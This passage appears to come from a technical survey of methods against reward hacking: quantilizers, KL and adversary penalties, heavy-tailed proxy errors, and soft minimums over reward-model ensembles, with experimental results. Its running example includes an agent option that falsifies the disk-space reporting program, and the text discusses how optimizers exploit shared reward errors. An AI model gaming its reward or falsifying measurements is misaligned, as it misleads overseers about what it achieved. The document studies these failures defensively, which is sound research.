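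For the storage agent with π₀ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), a quantilizer with f = 0.4 chooses Aggressive with probability 0.25 and Moderate with probability 0.75. With f = 0.1, it always chooses Aggressive.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out the property on which Taylor's guarantee depends. A quantilizer never chooses an option more than 1/f times as often as π₀ does. The KL penalty depends on the average logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), whereas the quantilizer puts a hard cap on the ratio itself. (The cap also keeps the KL divergence from exceeding log(1/f).)

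So if the options have hidden costs that are never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/f times that of π₀. For example, if an option's hidden cost is how far its return under C falls below its average return, the costs are 27.5 for Aggressive, 4.5 for Moderate and 0 for Cautious. The expected cost is then 4.1 for π₀ and 10.25 for the quantilizer with f = 0.4, which is the maximum the guarantee allows.

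Carey restates Taylor's results as a game against an adversary. The true reward is the proxy reward minus an unknown nonnegative loss, which the adversary chooses. The adversary can choose any loss whose expected value under π₀ is at most k. The policy with the best guarantee is a quantilizer, and its expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/f.

The best f depends on k. In the storage example, f = 0.1 gives the best guarantee if k is below 0.1, f = 0.4 if k is between 0.1 and 1.5, and f = 1 if k is higher. An engineer who considered C a serious possibility would have to allow for a k of 4.1, so she would have the agent follow the reference policy.

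The quantilizer's adversary can deduct much more than the KL adversary from the reward of a rare option. If π₀ chooses an option once in a million times, the KL adversary can deduct at most 13.8β from the option's reward. The quantilizer's adversary can deduct a million times k, because such a rare loss adds only k to the expected loss under π₀. A designer who worries about rare actions with disastrous hidden harms therefore gets more protection from the cap, if she can estimate k.

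Carey shows that the guarantee depends on how the proxy can err. If the proxy can both overestimate and underestimate the true reward without limit, only imitating π₀ has any guarantee. If it can overestimate the reward only by a bounded amount but underestimate it without limit, either full optimization or imitation has the best guarantee, and no intermediate quantilizer does. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In a repeated game, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately with f = 0.5 can make a sequence of 20 decisions about a million times more likely than it is under π₀.

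Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three tasks in which the proxy differed from the real objective. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The robot's proxy, for instance, was how far it leaned forward, and an agent that optimized it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations achieved a higher true reward than the optimizing agents in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with f = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while the tested agents only approximated one from a limited number of demonstrations.

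### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

The main result of Kwa and colleagues also concerns rare options with large errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls with its size under the reference policy. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x.

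If the reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀. The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of outputs with a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these outputs has a reward of at least t, so the expected reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

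(c/t) × log( 1 / P(reward > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

To illustrate the difference between tails, let c = 10 and, for simplicity, suppose every output has the same true utility. Compare an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ to one that exceeds t with probability exp(−t).

| Tail | Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward |
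|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 10 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can gain 15 points of worthless reward for almost no penalty, whatever β is. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence stays near 10. A heavy upper tail makes the soft maximum infinite here, just as heavy lower tails made the soft minimum minus infinity earlier.

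Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, where each step adds a word or part of a word and the reward depends only on the finished text. They also prove that if the true utility has light tails, it can't rise much while the KL divergence is small. The agent may then earn an enormous proxy reward while its true utility is about the same as the base model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. (The name is stronger than the result, which is that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does harm.)

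Light tails give a better outcome if the error is independent of the true utility. In that case, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that it has no upper bound. For example, if V and X are independent and normal under π₀, the optimum raises the average of each by its own variance divided by β. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward comes from true utility.

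Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a counterexample in which the error has light tails and averages zero for every value of V, but varies only when V is between −1 and 1. Selecting outputs with higher and higher proxy rewards then favours large errors, and the average true utility ends up no higher than 1. They suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found, in earlier experiments, that true performance fell when a language model optimized a reward model too strongly.

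The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that draws from π₀ but keeps only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, which makes it a quantilizer. Under somewhat stronger conditions, if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the true utility back to its average under π₀. Taylor's bound still applies at every f, but the agent gains nothing from a very small f.

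They tested whether current reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's rewards for random sequences and the larger model's rewards for the chat texts looked roughly normally distributed. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random sequences had heavy tails.

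They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy tails in those models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails in the total reward don't strictly prove that the error has light tails. Both models are also small by current standards.

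Clipping the reward at an upper limit removes the heavy tail but can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose task involves real large gains and losses. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to take them into account. Fixing the KL divergence at a target value, as some training programs do, doesn't help. Once the proxy reward is large, an agent with a fixed KL budget can gain more from severe reward hacking than from better answers.

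### Which errors each penalty covers

The adversary penalty protects against errors that the reward hypotheses disagree about, including a heavy-tailed error if at least one reasonably probable hypothesis doesn't share it. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses assign an output rewards of 1,000,000 and 0, and the first reward is a mistake. The guarantee for each hypothesis limits the soft minimum to at most 0.69θ, however large the mistaken reward becomes.

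The adversary penalty also works when the reference policy often takes the dangerous action. With the reference policy that deletes old files 60% of the time, the agent chose Aggressive 84% of the time under the policy penalty alone. Adding an adversary penalty of θ = 10 reduced this to about 31%.

The policy penalty protects against errors that all the hypotheses share, as long as the errors affect actions that π₀ rarely takes. Suppose the storage agent has a fourth option, Falsify, which changes the program that reports free disk space. All three hypotheses measure space with that program, so each gives Falsify a return of 12. The soft minimum for Falsify is therefore 12 at every θ, and an agent with only an adversary penalty would choose it. If π₀ gives Falsify a probability of one in a million, an agent with only a policy penalty of β = 1 would choose it about 0.04% of the time.

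This protection fails if the mistaken reward is large enough. If Falsify had a return of 20 under the hypotheses, the agent would choose it 55% of the time, because an action's weight in the policy grows exponentially with its reward, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity. A quantilizer with f = 0.4 would choose Falsify at most 2.5 times in a million, however high its return.

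Neither penalty helps when the hypotheses and the reference policy share a mistake. If the law required the company to erase personal data in the old files, as under the omitted hypothesis D, Moderate and Cautious would both be harmful. Engineers who didn't know about the requirement would supply a reference policy that usually keeps the files, and both penalties would push the agent towards keeping them.

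## Soft minimums over learned reward models

The reward for a language model usually comes from a neural network, which gives each response a single score and no probabilities. Developers can get a rough substitute for a posterior by training several reward models (an ensemble) on human preferences and treating each one as a reward hypothesis. Each of the n models gets probability 1/n unless the developers have a reason to trust some more than others.

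Reward models trained on the same preferences with the same settings can still disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten such models, which gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman, purely because of randomness in training. This spread indicates how far the data leave the scores undetermined, not the probability that people meant one thing instead of another. An ensemble would include a hypothesis like C, the lost audit records, only if training happened to produce it.

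### One adversary or one for each response

A developer with an ensemble can apply the soft minimum in two places. Let r_i(y) be the score that model i gives to response y, and let J_i(π) be the average of those scores over the responses that policy π produces. The whole-policy score is the penalized worst case as defined earlier:

V_θ(π) = −θ log Σ p_i exp(−J_i(π)/θ)

The per-response score takes a soft minimum for each response and then averages:

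W_θ(π) = Σ_y π(y) s(y), where s(y) = −θ log Σ p_i exp(−r_i(y)/θ)

Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be right. One response scores 10 under the first model and 0 under the second, and another does the reverse. A policy that produces each response half the time has a return of 5 under both models, so V_θ is 5 at every θ. But at θ = 1, each response on its own has a soft minimum of 0.69, so W_θ is 0.69.

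The per-response score can never be the higher of the two. By the variational formula, s(y) is a minimum over all distributions q, so for any particular q

s(y) ≤ Σ q_i r_i(y) + θ · KL(q‖p)

Averaging both sides over the responses, with the same q throughout, gives

W_θ(π) ≤ Σ q_i J_i(π) + θ · KL(q‖p)

This holds for every q, including the one that minimizes the right side, and that minimum is V_θ(π). The scores are equal only if the same q is the adversary's best choice for every response the policy uses. That happens when all the models give the same difference in reward between any two of those responses.

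In the storage example with both penalties (θ = 10 and β = 1), switching to a per-response adversary changed the policy from about (0.16, 0.78, 0.06) to (0.01, 0.93, 0.06). If the policy rarely deletes files, hypothesis C lowers its average reward only slightly, so the whole-policy adversary gains little by making C more likely. The per-response adversary raises the probability of C to 0.48 for Aggressive, no matter how rarely the policy chooses that option.

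*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an intermediate version. At each step of writing a response, the adversary chooses weights on several reward models to lower the expected value of the continuation. It can therefore choose different weights for different prompts, but it can't choose them separately for each possible continuation.

The appropriate version depends on what the ensemble represents. If the hypotheses are different readings of one designer's intention, only one is true, and it's true for every response. The even mixture above then earns 5 on average, but the per-response score doesn't reflect this.

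Errors in separately trained networks are different, because no single network need be right everywhere. Suppose a language model can give either of two responses to each prompt. The plain response scores 4 under both networks and is worth 4. The flawed response is worth nothing, but it fools one network into a score of 10 and gets 0 from the other. If each network is fooled on half the prompts, a policy that always gives flawed responses has a return of 5 under both. The whole-policy score prefers it to the plain policy, 5 to 4, while the per-response score at θ = 1 prefers the plain policy, 4 to 0.69. For protection against reward hacking of this sort, the extra pessimism is useful. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava robot was also safer when it chose the worst reward function again at every step.)

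Per-response scoring is easier to add to existing training code because s(y) replaces the usual reward. The whole-policy version averages each model's scores over a batch of responses, computes the tilted posterior from those averages, and uses the tilted weights to combine the scores for each response in the batch. Both versions run every reward model on every response.

However, per-response scoring makes the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward a bigger problem. People usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each network can add a different constant for every prompt without fitting the data any worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that these offsets don't change which response to a prompt scores highest when developers average the models. They can change it under a soft minimum, because a network whose scores are all 5 points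 too low on one prompt will have too much influence there. Subtracting each network's average score over a sample of responses to the same prompt removes the offset.

### One formula for three scoring rules

Hahami and colleagues use the per-response version. They replace the single score with a distribution p(r) over each response's reward, so the sum in s(y) becomes an average over that distribution, E_p[ exp(−r/θ) ].

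Researchers already had three common rules for combining reward models, which Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023. Hahami and colleagues show how each is related to the formula:

| Rule | Score of a response | Relation to the soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the models' scores | limit as θ grows |
| Worst-case optimization | lowest score | limit as θ falls to zero |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization | mean − λ × variance | exact for a Gaussian distribution, with λ = 1/(2θ) |

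This gives a developer a way to interpret λ, which was previously a number to tune. For example, a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to θ = 1. It also shows that the variance rule assumes the models' scores for a response are roughly Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the rule's success in earlier experiments indicates that scores in real ensembles are fairly symmetric with a single peak, but they add that a freely tuned λ may also be compensating for badly calibrated models.

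They derive a second formula from control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a problem of Bayesian inference. Imagine a yes-or-no variable O that records whether a response was optimal, and let the probability of "yes" be exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest is 0. If r is uncertain, the probability of "yes" is the average of exp(r/β). Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀ as the prior, then gives

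π(y | O = 1) ∝ π₀(y) E_p[ exp(r/β) ]

The best policy under a policy penalty is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r/β), so the uncertain reward has the same effect as a certain reward of

β log E_p[ exp(r/β) ]

This is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the score of a response instead of lowering it. For a symmetric distribution, the increase is exactly as large as the decrease under the adversarial formula at the same parameter value.

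The sign changes because the calculation starts from the assumption that the action was optimal and works back to which hypothesis is likely. If deleting the old files was optimal, then hypothesis A, under which nobody misses them, was probably right. At β = 10 the optimistic formula gives Aggressive a score of 8.61, above its average of 7.5, whereas the soft minimum at θ = 10 gives it 2.69. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic formula because they want to prevent reward hacking. A developer who wants pessimism has to add the adversary as a separate assumption, because Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward doesn't lead to pessimism by itself.

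### Using one parameter for both penalties

Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to β, the policy penalty that training already uses, which leaves no extra parameter to tune. They concede that the two parameters play different roles and need not be equal, and they allow θ to be any multiple of β.

The concession matters because a developer may want to raise one parameter and lower the other. A high β keeps the policy near the reference policy, but a high θ weakens the adversary. The table gives the storage agent's probabilities under per-response scoring with the original reference policy of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

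| β | θ | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

An engineer who raises β from 1 to 10 to keep the agent closer to past practice also makes it more likely to delete the files. The probability of Aggressive rises to 0.09 if θ is tied to β, but only to 0.01 if θ stays at 1. Hahami and colleagues say that the plain mean is nearly optimal when β is large, since all the rules then give about the same score. This follows from tying θ to β, because with a separate θ the rules can still give very different scores at a large β.

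Tying them has the opposite effect when β is small. With five equally weighted models and θ = 0.04, the soft minimum is at most 0.04 × log 5, or about 0.06 points, above the lowest score. If the scores vary by a point or more, the soft minimum is practically the hard minimum.

### When the variance rule fails

The variance rule keeps only the first two terms of the soft minimum's cumulant expansion. For Aggressive, which has mean 7.5 and variance 42.75, the omitted terms matter a lot.

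| θ | Mean − variance/(2θ) | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.29 | 7.27 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | −35.25 | −18.50 |

At θ = 10, the variance rule is too optimistic because it ignores the skew due to C. At θ = 0.5, it's far too pessimistic. It gives Aggressive a score of −35.25, but Aggressive's worst return under any hypothesis is −20, so no change in the hypotheses' probabilities could make its expected return that low.

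Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models. Eight give a suspect response a high score, and two give it a low one. As θ falls, the variance rule's value drops below the lowest of the ten scores, while the soft minimum approaches that score from above.

The variance rule can also reject a response that no reward model scores lower than the alternative. Suppose two reward models are equally likely. Both give the first response 0, while one gives the second response 0 and the other gives it 10. At θ = 1, the variance rule gives the second response 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, so it prefers the first, which gets 0. The soft minimum sensibly prefers the second response, giving it 0.69 and the first 0. More generally, raising one model's score lowers the variance rule's total once that score is more than θ above the mean. Training on the variance rule would then reward a language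 model for making such a response worse.

### Estimating the score from a few models

Ensembles are small because each member takes a lot of compute to train and run. Hahami and colleagues mention sizes of 3 to 10. They consider two ways to estimate the soft minimum from such a sample.

The direct method puts the models' scores into the formula. The estimate converges to the true soft minimum as the ensemble grows, but with a finite ensemble it is too high on average. The sample average of exp(−r/θ) is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so the expected logarithm of that average is below the logarithm of the true mean. The minus sign in the formula turns this into an overestimate. The bias is larger when the scores vary widely relative to θ, which is when pessimism matters most. A small θ also makes the estimate depend heavily on a single low score.

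The other method estimates the mean and variance and uses the variance rule. The variance estimate is poor when there are few models. For Gaussian scores, its relative error with K models is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for K = 5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this method as the default, because skew is even harder to estimate from a handful of models.

In the storage example, both methods can greatly overestimate the soft minimum. For Aggressive at θ = 10, the true value is 2.69. Over many samples of five hypotheses from the posterior, the direct estimate averages about 5.3 and the variance estimate averages 5.36. C is absent from 77% of the samples, and the direct estimate is then at least 6. This example is unusually skewed, but rare disasters are the reason for using a soft minimum. A designer worried about a particular disaster would do better to add it to the list of hypotheses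 by hand than to hope that a fifth or sixth network will represent it.

Hahami and colleagues describe one alternative to an ensemble, a Bayesian last layer, which gives a Gaussian distribution over each response's reward from one run of a single network. If that Gaussian is correct, the variance rule is exact. They also warn that ordinary preference data discard information about confidence, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label. Their paper contains these derivations and the ten-model illustration but no training runs, so it gives no evidence about how well the formula works on a real language model.

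### Experiments with pessimistic scoring

Experiments on the older rules began in 2023. Because human judgements are costly, researchers commonly use a stronger "gold" reward model instead. They train weaker proxy models on its preferences, optimize a language model against the proxies, and measure the result with the gold model. Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling, where a program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. They worked better when their models already differed before reward training than when the models differed only in their reward training.

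More recent results are mixed. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of five reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four public preference datasets. They tested the scoring rules on RewardBench, a benchmark where a reward model must identify the better of two responses.

| Scoring rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% |
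| Mean of five | 84.8% |
| Lowest of five | 82.4% |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 84.0% |

Averaging helped, and both forms of pessimism lost part or all of the gain. The differences are small, though, and pessimism is meant for responses that an optimizer finds by searching for a reward model's mistakes. Benchmark responses are not found this way, so a small loss of accuracy on ordinary responses could still be worth accepting.

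Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did test pessimism during training. They used one learned reward model and an adversary that could change the model's scores for each prompt's responses by at most δ in total. The table gives each method's highest gold reward on held-out prompts. PPO and GRPO are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that don't include this adversary.

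| Training method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

Guarding against the worst-case reward performed worse than using no pessimism, perhaps because it leads the agent to spread its probability evenly over several responses. An adversary with a total budget of δ does most damage by lowering the score of the policy's most likely response, so the worst case is the average reward minus δ times the largest probability of any response. Spreading the probability reduces that penalty. With three responses that score 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 4, the best policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though the first response scores higher than the second.

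Using regret, which compares the policy with the best one for the same changed rewards, leads to (0.625, 0.375, 0) instead. This suggests that pessimism about the total reward can do more harm than good. But the result is for the researchers' own method, whose adversary has a fixed budget around one reward model, so it doesn't show that a soft minimum over several models would fail.

Banerjee and colleagues instead use disagreement to scale the policy penalty. They multiply the penalty for each response by the variance of its reward, so the language model has to stay closer to its original behaviour where the reward is uncertain. In a simulation with three possible responses, ordinary optimization did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for their method. For each combination of model and reward source, they then trained 80 language models with each method.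 The average true reward varied less from run to run with the variance-weighted penalty.

This rule makes the agent less responsive to uncertain rewards, which isn't quite pessimism. The best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/(βσ²)), where σ² is the variance of the reward. At β = 1, a response with a reward of −2 keeps 14% of its original weight if the variance is 1 and 82% if it is 10. Higher variance therefore leaves a response with a negative reward more weight, whereas a soft minimum would lower its score further.

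### The exponential form in training

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on the exponential soft minimum over several models of the same human preferences. The closest is *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), which applies the same formula to separate criteria for a good response.

Their main experiment used 20,000 medical prompts, each with between 5 and 17 criteria. A language model judged whether a response met each criterion. For each prompt, the program generated 16 responses and rescaled the scores on every criterion to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then combined the criteria with a soft minimum, lowering θ from 2 to 0.5 during training. (The policy penalty was 0.04, so the researchers did not tie the parameters, though further rescaling makes a direct comparison rough.)

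The experiments used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained for 300 steps with five runs for each method and size, and tested on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench. "Best" is the average of each run's highest score during training, and "final" is the average score at the end.

| Scoring rule | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
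| Hard minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean − variance | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

The soft minimum's advantage is clearest at the end of training, by which point performance under the mean had collapsed at 7B and 14B. Its best scores are about the same as the strongest alternative's at 3B and 7B, and slightly higher at 14B. At 7B, its final score was no better than that of the variance rule or a single overall score from the judge. Final scores also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.04 for the soft minimum at 7B and 14B.

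The variance rule's coefficient of 1 corresponds to θ = 0.5, the soft minimum's final value of θ. The rule did well at 7B, where the researchers chose its coefficient, but badly by the end at 3B. The 3B result is consistent with the worry that the rule can penalize improvement, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The final score was also sensitive to the schedule for θ. In single runs at 7B, lowering θ from 2 to 0.5 gave a score of 0.204, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 gave 0.000. The researchers chose the schedule on the same medical task, without a separate development set, and then used it unchanged for the other model sizes.

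In another test, relevant to ensembles with an unreliable member, the researchers randomly flipped half the judgements on one criterion with the 3B model. The hard minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, and the soft minimum gave it 1.2 times. The noise did not detectably change HealthBench scores under either rule.

These results don't carry over directly to reward hypotheses. A good medical answer should be accurate, complete and clear, so a response that fails one criterion is worse, and penalizing imbalance makes sense even without uncertainty. Reward hypotheses are alternatives, so if A is true, a low score under C does no harm. The experiment is evidence that the exponential formula can be used in training without much extra computation and can be more stable than the mean or the minimum, but it doesn't show whether the formula reduces the damage from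 a mistaken reward.

Related methods differ in what they combine or how they combine it. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a soft minimum over returns on several objectives, but puts the weights inside the exponential, so they scale each return instead of acting as probabilities. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), the adversary tilts the weights on passages of text within the training loss, and there is no ensemble of reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble but takes a hard minimum for each response. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) replaces the exponential with a power function, which makes the agent's caution depend on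 the level of the reward.

### Errors that every model shares

A soft minimum penalizes a response only when the reward models disagree about it. If every model overrates a response, the soft minimum is also too high, as it was for the storage agent's Falsify option.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error. If h is any function that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The disagreement between the models also stays the same, so the scores fit both versions of the true quality equally well.

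Partly shared errors limit what extra models can contribute. If each of J models has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error in their mean has variance

σ² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ]

With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2.

The remaining error does more damage when a program chooses among more responses. Suppose the program generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Let v be the variance of the error in the mean, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any prompt-level offset, the expected overstatement of the selected response's quality is at most √(2v log K). For five models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another,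 the limit is 2.35 points for 100 responses and 3.32 for 10,000. If the errors were uncorrelated, it would be 1.36 for 100 responses. The same limits apply when the program selects by an equally weighted soft minimum, because that never exceeds the mean, but they don't guarantee that the selected response is good.

During training, language models tend to move towards responses that reward models score unreliably. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the responses that a language model produced during training and divided them by whether they contained a word choice that the preference data did not support. They paired each response with one from the original language model and checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.9% of pairs for supported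 responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Dai and colleagues point out that all the members of an ensemble may make the same mistakes on unsupported responses.

Sun and colleagues found that disagreement among the five models in their ensemble did not indicate that a response was unfamiliar. The spread of the models' rewards was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, although the training data resembled only the chat. Sun and colleagues also trained a single network to output a mean and a standard deviation. Its uncertainty, in a measure based on how much its reward distributions overlapped, was noticeably higher on the unfamiliar data. Afrin and Shihab also cite an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related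 to its error.

Finding shared errors therefore requires outside information about quality. A stronger judge can supply some, but its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two independent judges can correct for this. If we measure the ensemble's errors against each judge separately, the judges' independent mistakes cancel in the covariance between the two sets of measurements. They recommend judges that work in different ways, such as a program that checks exact answers and a separate language model. The experiments with gold reward models have the same limitation as a single judge, because they can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the ensemble.
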